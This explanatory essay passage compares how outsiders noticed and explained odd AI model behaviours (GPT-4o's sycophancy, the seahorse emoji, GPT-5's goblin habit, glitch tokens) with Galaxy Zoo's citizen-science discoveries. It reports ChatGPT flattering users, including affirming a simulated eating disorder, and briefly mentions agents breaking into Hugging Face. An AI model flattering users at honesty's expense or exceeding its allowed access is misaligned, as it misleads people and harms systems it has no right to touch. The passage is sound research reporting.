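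OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of honesty. Some replies were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, cites a test reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, including one that praised hunger as a "clean burn".

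By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that the update was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI first explained only that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. In *2nd May 2025*, Willison (2025) called that explanation "relatively thin" and was much happier with the second, which he compared to a good report on a service failure.

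That second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company updates a model. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked good by itself. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment removing the changes one at a time.

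OpenAI had four chances to catch the problem before the release:

- **Automated tests.** These covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests that it used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although it had research under way on related subjects.
- **Safety tests.** They mostly looked for harm that a malicious user might cause, which flattery is not.
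- **A trial with a small number of users.** They seemed to like the new model. The trial measured ratings and usage, and a flattering model may well do better on both.
- **Experts who chatted with the model.** Some of them said that it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody specifically named sycophancy.

OpenAI trusted the numbers over the experts' impression, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call". The trial could not serve as an independent check on the new reward signal, because both treated users' immediate approval as evidence of quality. People inside and outside the company had noticed something the tests missed by chatting freely with the model.

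OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes included too little about what had changed.

### The seahorse emoji

There is no seahorse emoji, but many people are sure they remember one, and many chatbots answer as if it exists. In 2025, users who asked ChatGPT whether there was one often got a "yes" followed by a fish, a unicorn, a dragon and other wrong emoji, with apologies in between. Some replies ran to hundreds of emoji.

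Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* traces the first known report of the behaviour to a post on X on 8 October 2024, which received eight likes in a year. Two days later somebody posted a similar conversation on Reddit. The topic then attracted only occasional attention until 6 September 2025, when another X user posted a screenshot of the same behaviour that got more than 16,000 likes within a month.

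Anyone with a chatbot could check in a minute whether it went wrong when asked for a seahorse emoji. Five days after the viral post, a hobbyist site called *Seahorse Benchmark* was scoring models on how far they went wrong. One round of testing took 360 requests and cost about 27 cents. Journalists got mixed results. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire* reported that GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 both failed, while AI Mode in Google's search engine correctly answered that the emoji didn't exist. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* found that Google's Gemini and Meta AI also got it right. However, Know Your Meme has a screenshot of Gemini calling itself "a prison for emojis", though the screenshot doesn't show what instructions that copy of Gemini had received.

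Tangermann attributed the behaviour to sycophancy, the model's tendency to please the user, but that is unlikely to be the main cause. The question is neutral, and a sycophantic model could just answer "yes" and stop. Sycophancy doesn't explain why the model produces the wrong emoji, corrects itself and then does it again.

The day after the viral post, Jasper Hajonides van der Meulen published the first detailed theory in a blog post, which Know Your Meme summarises. He suggested that ChatGPT splits "seahorse" into "sea" and "horse", ends up among emoji for sea creatures, and outputs a tropical fish. Its training text often contains statements followed by corrections, so a correction is then the most likely continuation.

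Brian Huang's explanation, which *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes, deals better with the first wrong emoji. Before a model produces a token, it holds a list of numbers, h, that represents what should come next. It then gives each token t in the vocabulary a score:

score(t) = h · wₜ

Here wₜ is the embedding that the model uses for writing token t, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. For a horse emoji, h combines something like "horse" with something like "emoji", and the right token gets the highest score. For a seahorse, the model builds a similar combination, but there is no token to match it. The highest score goes to something close, such as a horse, a fish or a dragon. (An emoji can take more than one token, but the principle is the same.)

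The model can't detect the error until the wrong emoji becomes part of the text. The next prediction then starts from "the seahorse emoji is" followed by a unicorn, and the likely continuation is a correction. The correction also needs a seahorse emoji, so the same thing happens again.

Theia Vogel, an AI researcher who writes software for examining and steering models, tested this account about a month after the viral post. Vogel used the logit lens, a technique that reads the model's internal state partway through its calculation to see which tokens it would produce at that point. In an open-weights Llama model, the middle layers held something like "sea", "horse" and the beginning of an emoji, as the explanation predicts. Vogel also found that several models answered "yes" in 83% to 100% of attempts when asked whether a seahorse emoji exists. It is less certain why they say yes. The training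 text may contain people's false memories of the emoji, or the models may infer that it exists because so many other sea creatures have one. A Reddit user got a similar response by asking about a dragonfly emoji, which does not exist either.

The companies do not appear to have published their own explanation or said whether they had seen the behaviour in testing.

### Goblins

In the most thoroughly explained case so far, OpenAI's GPT-5 models started using goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors, for instance calling a software bug a little goblin. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes how the company traced the habit.

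After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users said it was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal habits. Users had not complained about goblins, but a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not alarmed and did not pursue it further.

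Both staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a clue. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" option accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. By these figures, goblins came up about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in others.

The hidden instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To look for the rest, OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style unintentionally gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

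That still didn't explain why goblins appeared for users who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI tracked the words through training and found that they increased by almost the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although only the Nerdy answers earned the reward. It also described how the habit could reinforce itself, since developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for further training. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training examples, it found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

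This is good evidence that the reward caused the habit, since OpenAI looked at the training process directly. The evidence that it spread from one personality to the others is weaker. The two rates could have risen together because of some other common cause, and OpenAI did not report training the model again without the reward. Nobody outside the company can check the figures. If the account is right, it also corrects a simple reading of "Simulators", because the characters share one network and a habit trained into one can turn up in all of them.

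OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. When employees tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, they noticed goblins at once, and the company added an instruction telling the model not to mention them.

This instruction made the story public. Codex's code is open, and Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the file containing the instruction appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in the same week as OpenAI's explanation. The file told the model twice never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. *‘GPT-5.5’ directory*, a reading list on gwern.net, includes a post by a user named Folkestad, who looked through the instructions because they were available. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed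 a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* suggests that OpenAI published its account because of the public discussion. OpenAI also gave readers a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so they could see the goblins for themselves.

### A find by the laboratory itself

In its May 2025 technical report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described conversations between two copies of the model that had been given no task. Nearly all of the conversations soon turned to consciousness and the copies' own existence, and many ended in gratitude, spiritual language, emoji and near silence. The researchers called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to fall into from different starting points. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of tests in which the model had a specific task, sometimes a harmful one. Anthropic wrote that it had not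 intentionally trained the model to do this, and it did not identify a cause.

The set-up was much closer to what hobbyists do than to an ordinary safety test, because nobody had decided in advance what to look for. An outsider, Andy Ayrey, had already found something similar in an earlier model. In 2024 he published transcripts of two copies of Claude 3 Opus left to talk to each other, and their conversations also turned to mysticism. Anthropic ran enough conversations to measure how often this happened, which an outsider who posts the most striking transcripts doesn't do. Without such counts, people can easily read too much into a single dramatic conversation, as with the users who conclude that a chatbot has "awakened", or the more elaborate theories about " petertodd".

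The five cases differ most in who could check the behaviour and in how the cause became known:

| Behaviour | Who could reproduce it | Time to an explanation | Had the developer seen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney (2023) | People in the Bing preview, in long conversations, for about ten days | About a week for a partial one | A user had complained three months earlier |
| GPT-4o's flattery (2025) | Any ChatGPT user, for about four days | Eight days | Some testers had felt that something was off |
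| Seahorse emoji (2024–25) | Anyone, on several companies' models | Eleven months from the first post, one day from the viral one | Not known |
| Goblins (2025–26) | Many users, but only in some replies | Over five months from the first measurement | Yes, from November 2025 |
| Claude's spiritual turn (2025) | Anyone able to connect two copies of the model | None established | Yes, it made the find |

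The seahorse failure is the only one of these that outsiders explained. Huang and Vogel could do this because it also occurred in a model with open weights, which Vogel could look inside. The flattery and the goblins came from reward signals that only OpenAI could inspect, and users could not have discovered those signals by talking to ChatGPT.

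## How much access does an outsider need?

Outsiders can have several levels of access to a model, from a chat window to a copy they can download and examine, and each level makes a different kind of anomaly visible.

### From a chat window to the training data

A chat user sees only a model's finished replies, which is enough to notice behaviour that is obviously wrong. Willison, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, describes GPT-4 reading that string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". He suggests that it comes from davidjl123, a user with 163,477 posts on r/counting, the Reddit community that GPT-2's " SolidGoldMagikarp" token also came from. A chat user can find a failure like this by luck, but can't easily tell how often it happens, and the company may change the model the next day.

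A programming interface lets the user choose the exact model, set the temperature and send the same prompt thousands of times to measure how often a response occurs. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT in February 2023, Watkins (2023, *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*) kept using the older models in OpenAI's Playground, a web page that offered these settings. He asked one of them 2,000 times for a poem about " petertodd", and 52% of the poems mentioned " Leilan", another glitch token. Someone who saw only one poem about a moon goddess called Leilan would probably have taken it for a random mistake.

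Log-probabilities show how likely the model was to write something else, so they can expose a problem even when the reply looks normal. *AnomaLLMy* (Waligóra, 2024) searched GPT-4's vocabulary for tokens that left the model unusually uncertain about what came next. The search needed only API access, cost $24.39, and flagged 413 major and 65 minor anomalies.

Embeddings can reveal an anomaly before the model generates any text. Rumbelow and Watkins found the first glitch tokens this way, when they kept seeing the same strings at the centres of unrelated groups of embeddings.

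An outsider with the full weights can run a private copy of the model that the developer can't take back, alter it, and read its intermediate calculations, as Vogel did with the seahorse emoji.

Training data can show where an anomaly came from. Watkins reports that a commenter called nostalgebraist searched the public 20% of GPT-2's tokenizer text and found garbled log files from the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons, which explained how its characters' names had become tokens.

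Access may also affect how people work. In informal notes on OpenAI's programming interface, the AI researcher David Krueger argued that full access gives people a different mindset: "You play with it on a whim and discover random unexpected things." He was partly guessing, since he had spent only a few hours in the Playground. Watkins also found something unexpected on a whim, though his model ran on a company's servers. He had been politely asking a GPT-3 model to repeat " petertodd", and when he added "immediately!" to the request, the model spelled out a message that began "N-O-T-H-I-N-G-I-S-F-A-I-R".

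### Telling models apart by their glitches

An experiment by janus shows how much an outsider can learn from a programming interface that returns log-probabilities. LessWrong's list of posts on glitch tokens dates the experiment to 9 February 2023, four days after the first post by Rumbelow and Watkins.

The idea came from a collaborator who writes as jdp. When a model is given an input unlike anything in its training, its answer may look like noise, but it comes from the same network that produces its other answers, so models with a common origin should make similar mistakes. jdp hoped that developers could eventually use such mistakes to recognise early in training that a model was learning to behave dangerously, and abandon it. janus applied the idea to a simpler problem, identifying the base model OpenAI had used to make each of its assistant models.

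Glitch tokens suited the purpose because training had barely touched them. janus guessed that their embeddings were still close to their random starting values, and that a model's odd answers depended on which ordinary tokens happened to lie nearby. Models that shared a starting point would then share the odd answers. The test went as follows:

1. Ask an assistant model to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and find a token that it is strongly inclined to write in reply.
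2. Give the same prompt to five base models.
3. Read off the probability that each base model gives to that token.
4. If one base model gives it a much higher probability than the others do, that model is the likely parent.

| Assistant model | Token it favoured | Best match | Probability in best match | Probability in runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | "dist" (99.84%) | code-davinci-002 | 32.74% | 0.06% |
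| text-davinci-002 | "dis" (99.99%) | code-davinci-002 | 32.04% | 0.04% |
| text-curie-001 | "Go" (11.91%) | curie | 2.79% | 0.007% |
| text-babbage-001 | "An" (65.17%) | babbage | 0.46% | 0.19% |
| text-ada-001 | "Re" (24.43%) | ada | 0.30% | 0.20% |

The first two rows are a check on the method, because people already knew that both assistants came from code-davinci-002. The match for curie is also convincing. The last two matches are weak, and a reader said the ada result should not count as a solid success. Two other assistants matched none of the base models.

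Lowering the temperature helps with the assistants. If a model gives token i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature T the program picks it with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Two tokens at 60% and 40% become 69% and 31% at a temperature of 0.5, and at 0 the first wins every time. A strong habit such as "distribute" therefore shows up in every reply, without random variation to obscure it.

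Sampling the base models at a low temperature can hide the evidence. Code-davinci-002 was almost equally likely to begin "distribute" or "disperse", but at temperature 0 it would write only the first, hiding its link to text-davinci-002, which writes "disperse". Sampling at a higher temperature is no better for the smaller models. In 1,000 replies, babbage would produce the telltale token about five times and ada about twice, which is too small a difference to rely on. The log-probabilities give both rates from one request to each model.

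Token probabilities can also mislead. Although text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 share a parent model, text-davinci-002 gave "dist" a chance of about one in 250 million. janus's explanation was that its later training had pushed nearly all the probability onto its first choice, whatever that was. Anyone who compared the two models without their parent might have concluded that they were unrelated.

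The test gives good evidence of ancestry, at least for the larger models. It gives weaker evidence of why the answers match, because an assistant inherits both its base model's random starting values and everything that model has learned.

### Reading a model's output matrix

An outsider who has a model's weights can look for anomalies without prompting it. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, a 2026 paper by Hisashi Miyashita, does this with the output matrix, which has one row for each token. The model multiplies this matrix by its internal state to score every possible next token.

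Miyashita used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that rewrites a matrix as a product of three others:

W = U S Vᵀ

Each column of V is a direction in which h can point. S gives each direction's overall strength, and U shows how much each token's score rises when h points that way. For each of the 30 strongest directions, Miyashita listed the 20 tokens whose scores rose most. The calculation takes five lines of code. Because the sign of each direction is arbitrary, tokens with large negative values belong to the same pattern, but the list omits them.

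The lists differed between models. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the strongest direction favoured English words printed with the long s, which went out of use around 1800. This suggests that the training text included many scanned old books. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, several of the most tightly grouped lists consisted of Korean characters, while most of the others mixed unrelated languages and subjects. Several Qwen lists contained words that Miyashita considered too offensive to publish. They appeared in both the base model and the assistant made from it, so the assistant training had not removed them. He found no offensive lists in Gemma or in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

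Readers of the paper can't judge the withheld words for themselves, but because the model's weights are open, they can download it and run the five lines.

Miyashita contrasts these words with glitch tokens. A word that occurs very often in training, in similar company, leaves a strong pattern in the matrix, whereas a token that hardly ever occurs leaves almost none. To find the second kind he gave each token t a score:

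score(t) = Σ Sᵢ |U(t, i)|

Miyashita's score for a token adds up how strongly it takes part in every direction. On gpt-oss-120b, 9,819 tokens (4.9% of the vocabulary) fell below his cut-off. They included unused placeholders, Chinese lottery spam and a Chinese string that users had already reported as a glitch token. Recovering one known case is a weak test, and Miyashita says he hasn't yet compared the results with existing lists.

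The claim that the offensive words were too common is also an inference, since nobody outside Alibaba can count them in the training text. Miyashita bases it on the words appearing among the strongest directions, a finding that is much firmer than the explanation. In this Qwen model, the second direction has a strength of 22.9 and the twentieth still has 14.3, so a high rank doesn't mean very much.

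### What an open model revealed about a closed one

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models with open weights, in August 2025. The company briefly described the training text as trillions of tokens with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and said it had filtered out harmful content, especially on hazardous biology. The models use the same basic vocabulary as GPT-4o and GPT-5, so an outsider could find suspicious tokens in the open models and then try them on the closed ones.

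In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) did that within weeks by measuring the length of every token's embedding. About 936 were very short, around 2 units, and most of these were placeholders or bytes that had probably never occurred in training. The longest, at over 200 units, included ordinary words such as " accordingly" and " code". Among the longest outside English were phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites. This was surprising because weight decay should have shrunk the embeddings of unused tokens.

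Finke then took 50 of the Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and asked several OpenAI models to translate each one and name its language, four times per model. GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. Claude 4, which he used as a control, was always right, so the phrases were not hard to translate. Unlike Claude 4, GPT-5 receives each phrase as a single token, without its individual characters, so it can translate the phrase only if it learned the meaning during training.

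Partial learning produces odder results. Asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a word in Malayalam that apparently means "people".

The test shows that some of these phrases were in GPT-5's training data, but not where they came from. Phrases that the models recognised tended to get more hits on GitHub (the correlation was 0.448), which hosts spam as well as lists of strings for moderators to block. Finke notes that a phrase with many hits there may just be common across the internet. A model trained only on the block lists might pass the same test, so the result doesn't establish that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on the adult websites themselves. One reader also objected that too many things affect an embedding's length for it to be conclusive by itself. This is a fair criticism of the length measurements, but the translation test doesn't depend on them.

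Miyashita's results are also a reason to be cautious about length. Finke found Chinese lottery phrases among the longest embeddings for reading tokens, but Miyashita found that similar phrases have some of the lowest scores in the matrix for writing them. Neither analysis explains why.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, went further and estimated how common particular content was in the training data. Byte-pair encoding adds the most frequent strings to the vocabulary first, so a token's position roughly indicates how common it was. The method held up on C4 and the Pile, two public training datasets where they could check their estimates. For GPT-4o, they estimated that about 0.5% of the web pages in the training data related to a single Japanese adult-film actress. But token positions reflect the text OpenAI used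 to build the vocabulary, and the true share could be far lower if the company cleaned that text before training the model on it.

### The end of GPT-3

OpenAI could withdraw the models that janus and Watkins had studied. In March 2023 it announced the end of its Codex models, the family that included code-davinci-002. Willison (2023) complained in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API* that users had only three days' notice.

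Later that year, OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* gave 4 January 2024 as the last date for twelve older GPT-3 models, which three newer models would replace. The twelve included all seven assistants and four of the five base models in janus's test, so nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the test. The company also said it had no plans to release new models through the interface that let users supply any text for the model to continue. Its newer interface takes a conversation as input.

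In April 2023 Watkins urged readers to try his prompts soon, because he didn't know how long the models would last. *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, published in January 2024, describes his return to the glitch-token work in the models' final days to deal with loose ends. He gave examples of unfinished research on how the models worked and asked OpenAI to reconsider shutting them down, or at least to give researchers some continuing access.

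For most of his " petertodd" prompts, Watkins published files of about 250 replies, along with control runs on randomly chosen tokens. People can still reanalyse those replies, but they can't run new prompts on the models.

For new work on glitch tokens in general, it makes sense to use an open model, which won't change or disappear halfway through a project. Researchers can also imitate a glitch token in one by feeding it random numbers in place of an embedding. But open models couldn't have kept the research on " petertodd" going, because the token's strangest behaviour occurred only in particular GPT-3 models that were never open.

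### Open data in astronomy

Galaxy Zoo's volunteers had nearly full access from the start. The Sloan survey published its data and the tools for searching them, and Galaxy Zoo added the links from each image that Darch describes. FermatsBrother could write his own search for Peas without asking permission.

Lintott argued in a guest post for Google's policy blog that published data is "only the beginning of what’s needed". His example was the Kepler space telescope, which monitored some 150,000 stars for the slight dimming caused by a planet passing in front. Anyone could download the measurements, but people with no technical training needed a website, Planet Hunters, to search them. Its volunteers found a likely planet and modelled it long before the science team got to it. He credits the discovery of the Peas to Galaxy Zoo's interface and to the Sloan team's openness with its tools as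 well as its data. He ran these projects, so he had an interest in the argument, but the history of the Peas supports him, because most of the people who posted spectra in the thread started after Nowell had shown them how.

Van Arkel needed only a picture to ask what Hanny's Voorwerp was, which is comparable to having only a chat window with a language model. Answering the question took a new spectrum, because the archive didn't have one. Glitch tokens took more access to discover than to confirm. Rumbelow and Watkins first saw them in the embeddings, and anyone with ChatGPT could then easily confirm them.

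The survey also kept its data, so an astronomer who doubts a detail of the Peas can look up the same objects today. Anyone checking a detail of " petertodd" has only Watkins's files.

### What remains out of sight in 2026

Outsiders now have far more open models to study than Watkins did in 2023, and they can work quickly. The experiments for the catalogue of glitch tokens in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, by a LessWrong user called henry, took about a day. OpenAI's main models are still available only through its own services, and it still retires them. Its retirement list gives 11 December 2026 as the end date for o3, GPT-5 pro and GPT-5 nano, with six months' notice. After that, any findings about those models that outsiders haven't documented will be as hard to check as those about GPT-3.

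Access is a problem with current models as well as old ones. Models now do much of their work in long agent runs, where a model works on a task for hours, using tools such as a web browser and sometimes exchanging messages with other agents. The person who set the task may read only the result, and other people see nothing. Open weights let outsiders run their own agents, but odd behaviour in a company's agents may depend on instructions, tools and other agents that exist only inside the company. The independent inquiry into the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, depended on records that OpenAI held.

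## How does a stray observation reach someone who can test it?

Most outsiders who notice something odd can't test it themselves, so their observation has to reach someone who has the right equipment, data or access and who takes an interest. Van Arkel, for example, could not take a spectrum of the blue smudge, and a ChatGPT user can't inspect OpenAI's reward signals.

Astronomy already had a formal route for reporting some kinds of discovery. Marshall and colleagues describe how amateurs report a new asteroid. The observer compares the object's position with catalogues and, if nothing matches, sends a report to the Minor Planet Center, the international clearing house for such reports. Once observers have followed the object on at least two nights, it gets a provisional designation, and an electronic circular announces it to other astronomers. This works because everybody knows what an asteroid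 report must contain and who should receive it, but there was no such procedure for reporting a blue smudge beside a galaxy.

### The forum

The Galaxy Zoo forum had no required format. Any registered volunteer could start a thread with a picture and a question, and anybody could reply. Other volunteers often answered first, as they did when they worked out much of the Peas' spectrum before an astronomer joined in. Some also turned long threads into usable data. Massimo Mezzoprete, a volunteer in Rome who posted as Half65, wrote a program that extracted the survey's identification numbers from the thread on overlapping galaxies, looked up each object's position and brightness, and produced a document with one page per object.

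Keel believes that he looked at every galaxy ever posted in the forum's image threads, tens of thousands in all. He could easily see what was new there, and on many working days he spent about two hours on the forum. He had joined to find pairs of overlapping galaxies, in which dust in the nearer galaxy dims the light of the one behind, and his list eventually had almost 2,000 pairs. He suggests that he could be there so often partly because his job was secure.

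Even with this much attention, people could miss a find. Keel had already joined the forum when van Arkel posted her question, so he probably saw the picture months before the team took much interest in it, but he was looking for something else.

Keel at first ignored repeat reports of the same pair of galaxies, and only later realised that they could show how complete his list was. One simple way to estimate this uses two separate batches of reports. If the batches contain n₁ and n₂ objects, and m objects appear in both, the total number is roughly

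N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If one batch has 200 objects, another has 100, and 50 are in both, then the first batch contains half of the second. It probably also contains about half of all the objects, which makes the total about 400. The estimate is too low if some objects are much easier to notice than others, because the easy ones tend to be in both batches. Keel also regrets not recording who posted each pair and when, which would have been simple at the time.

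### From a thread to a telescope

After an astronomer took an interest, the next step often depended on personal contacts. The Teacup, one of the first Voorwerpjes, got its first spectrum because Michael Crenshaw, an astronomer from another university, came to Alabama to examine a student's thesis. Keel showed him the survey's data on the galaxy, and Crenshaw telephoned Justin Gagne, a student at his own university who was using a suitable telescope that night.

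Other finds were only partly followed up. The volunteer Jonathan Bennett came across a planetary nebula, a shell of gas thrown off by a dying star, in the survey's pictures. Keel has images of it through two narrow filters and thinks it deserves a short paper, but nobody had written one by May 2020, when he wrote his recollections.

A more regular route opened in September 2017, when the institute that runs the Hubble telescope asked for projects to fill gaps in the telescope's schedule, each long enough for an observation of about 11 minutes. Keel compares the call to an idea of Lintott's, "we found an unusual thing and want to look at it". The team won 300 observations and had up to 1,100 candidates, so it put them online and let the public vote on a five-point scale for about three weeks. Volunteers also checked the final list and found objects listed twice under different names. Two years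 into the programme, Hubble had observed 75 of the candidates. Some had by then been known for a decade, and Hubble could observe them only because the programme used time that nobody else could.

### Departures from the assigned task

Darch followed the project through its first four years and interviewed 13 people connected with the team and 14 volunteers. The team had expected volunteers only to classify galaxies. That changed with the Green Peas, because the astronomers could see on the forum that the volunteers were organising research and analysing data themselves.

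*The epistemic culture in an online citizen science project*, by Kasperowski and Hillman (2018), studies such departures in general. They call the course of action a project lays down its "program" (in Galaxy Zoo, the classification protocol) and behaviour that goes against it an "antiprogram". According to the University of Gothenburg's summary of the research, *Citizen Scientists Developing Expertise on Galaxy Images*, they used 675,000 discussion threads to look for cases where somebody had seen something that did not fit the protocol.

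Most volunteers who hoped they had made a discovery learned from scientists that they had found an artefact, a mark left by the instrument. Many did not pursue it further, but others became curious about artefacts, and some learned to tell from a picture which instrument had taken it. The researchers had not foreseen this expertise, and no task had required it. It is useful because a volunteer who can recognise an artefact can answer a newcomer's question without involving an astronomer.

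The project used such reports. In one case, volunteers noticed a part of the sky that was full of artefacts and nicknamed a "cosmic scarf". Galaxy Zoo (2012) explained on its blog that it had deliberately let some doubtful images through, because a stricter computer filter would also have removed good galaxies. It planned to delete the whole area and use people's classifications and tags to find the remaining artefacts.

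Darch says the team also responded by putting volunteers' discoveries in its recruitment material and by starting new projects, including Planet Hunters, whose main goal he says was serendipitous discovery. That is a loose use of the term, because Planet Hunters asked people to look for planets, so a planet found there is the result of a designed search.

### Talk

The team's most direct response was to replace the forum with Talk, which Darch says was meant to bring the most promising posts to the scientists' attention. Christian, Lintott and colleagues (2012) write in *Citizen Science* that scientists should see a question or discovery only when it needs expert input, to save their time, and that nothing should get lost.

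In Talk, a volunteer can comment on an image straight after classifying it, without starting a thread or copying the image. In the version that researchers studied in 2013, comments were limited to 140 characters. Volunteers can add hashtags, which gather images with the same feature from across the project, and save images in collections. Talk also has separate boards for longer conversations about science, requests for help and general chat.

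These features make reporting easier, but hashtags only help if people describe an object in similar words, and training may make that harder. In *The training–discovery paradox*, Ogunseye, Parsons and colleagues (2026) taught some participants explicit rules for identifying a category, then showed them things that belonged to no category they had learned. These participants tended to describe what the new thing lacked ("it doesn't have blue wings"), while untrained participants were more likely to mention features it had, such as red spots. A second experiment, in which 84 other people wrote down their answers, showed the same pattern. Descriptions of what is missing are hard to search for, since countless unrelated objects lack blue wings. Van Arkel's "blue stuff below", by contrast, gave a colour and a position.

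The aims of saving scientists' time and losing nothing also conflict, because whoever decides which comments need an expert may not recognise an important one. In practice a few experienced volunteers do much of this sorting. Keel no longer follows everything himself and relies on moderators to tell him about threads he should see. Their reports have become more sophisticated. Some now include Hubble archive images, and some volunteers check a European archive of spectra to see whether a cloud shows the helium line that mattered so much for Hanny's Voorwerp.

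### How many posts get an answer

The best measurements are in *Why Won't Aliens Talk to Us?* by Luczak-Roesch, Tinati and colleagues. It covers ten Zooniverse projects between December 2010 and July 2013, with 250,071 users, 51 million classifications and 663,791 posts on Talk, the Zooniverse discussion forum.

Only a minority of users posted. The paper puts the share at 40.5%, but its count of 47,141 people who posted gives about 19%. On Galaxy Zoo, 6,424 people posted and 46,487 classified, a ratio of about 14%. Fewer than 1% of users wrote more than 70% of the posts. Zooniverse has acknowledged on its blog that research teams often spend hours on Talk while some volunteers do not know it exists.

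About 91% of all posts were the short comments attached to images, and most of those comments got no reply. The two kinds of discussion on Galaxy Zoo differed sharply:

| | Comments on an image | Science board |
|---|---|---|
| Threads | 50,303 | 39 |
| Threads with only one post | 55% | 15% |
| Median response time | 22 hours | 13 hours |

Many comments on images are remarks or tags that need no answer, so the lack of replies doesn't mean that more than half of the volunteers' questions went unanswered. People who go to the trouble of using the Science board probably also have clearer questions. But volunteers can most easily report an off-task observation in an image comment, where a reply is least likely.

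Luczak-Roesch and colleagues did not separate scientists' replies from volunteers', so these figures don't show how often an expert answered. For comments on Galaxy Zoo images, the rate can't have been more than 45%, the share of threads with a second post. Scientists also read posts without replying, as Keel must often have done.

### What an open route costs

In Galaxy Zoo's early years, nobody was paid to work on its science full time, and the original members later moved to posts that left them less time for it. Keel remembers this as a shock to volunteers who were used to talking with them. New students and postdocs partly made up for the loss. Nobody has measured how many observations went unnoticed as a result.

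According to Keel, some volunteers expected the team to have vast resources and became demanding when research was slow. One of the most vocal complainers later took a leading part in the Hubble programme. A very small number of volunteers threatened team members or reported imagined ethical breaches to bodies that had to investigate every complaint. The forum banned several people.

The open route also produced many accurate but useless reports. The team once mirrored some of the images at random to check whether an apparent excess of spirals turning one way was real or came from how people classified them. Volunteers who followed the link to the survey's own page noticed the mirroring and sent in many bug reports. The team had no reliable way to warn everyone, and some volunteers felt that it had lied to them.

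A similar dispute broke out in January 2011, after a scientist announced that some images would contain simulated active nuclei and called them "fake". Darch counted 28 comments on the blog and 130 posts on the forum. The same volunteer had started the criticism in both places, and others kept referring to that volunteer's arguments. A trusted forum moderator did much to calm people down. Darch concludes that a project should assign one team member to read the forum regularly, because otherwise scientists will look at it only now and then.

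The team eventually froze the forum and moved discussion to Talk. Keel, who thinks he was the last member of the science team who still liked the forum, says that the software had become impossible to maintain. He says that a few posters who came close to accusing his whole profession of fraud had probably made matters worse. Because of them, his daily look through the images felt like a chore for the first time.

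### Reporting odd behaviour in a language model

There is no single forum for reporting odd behaviour in language models. For glitch tokens, the closest equivalent to the Galaxy Zoo forum was LessWrong, where Rumbelow and Watkins posted. Its readers included people who trained models, and readers could build on one another's comments. Social media reaches far more people but has no equivalent of Keel, who read posts that nobody else had noticed. The first known post about the seahorse emoji went almost unnoticed.

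Feedback sent through a chatbot's buttons goes straight to the company. Other users can't see it, so they can't discover, as the Pea hunters did, that they have noticed the same thing. A thumbs-down also gives little information about what went wrong. Such ratings probably helped cause GPT-4o's flattery, which users made known through complaints in their own words.

Direct reports can work if the fault is specific and the developer is easy to reach. Google's Gemma team fixed the tokenizer error that Land and Bartolo reported. But the early complaint on Microsoft's own support forum about its rude chatbot did not stop the launch.

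The delays in four of the cases were as follows:

| Find | First post | First response from someone with relevant expertise | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanny's Voorwerp | 13 August 2007 | Exact date unknown; the team took an interest in late December 2007 | Spectrum on 8 January 2008, after 21 weeks; fading quasar proposed in the 2009 paper |
| Green Peas | 12 August 2007, when van Arkel's thread began | 14 December 2007, after almost 18 weeks | Cause of the colour on 15 December 2007; paper on the class in 2009 |
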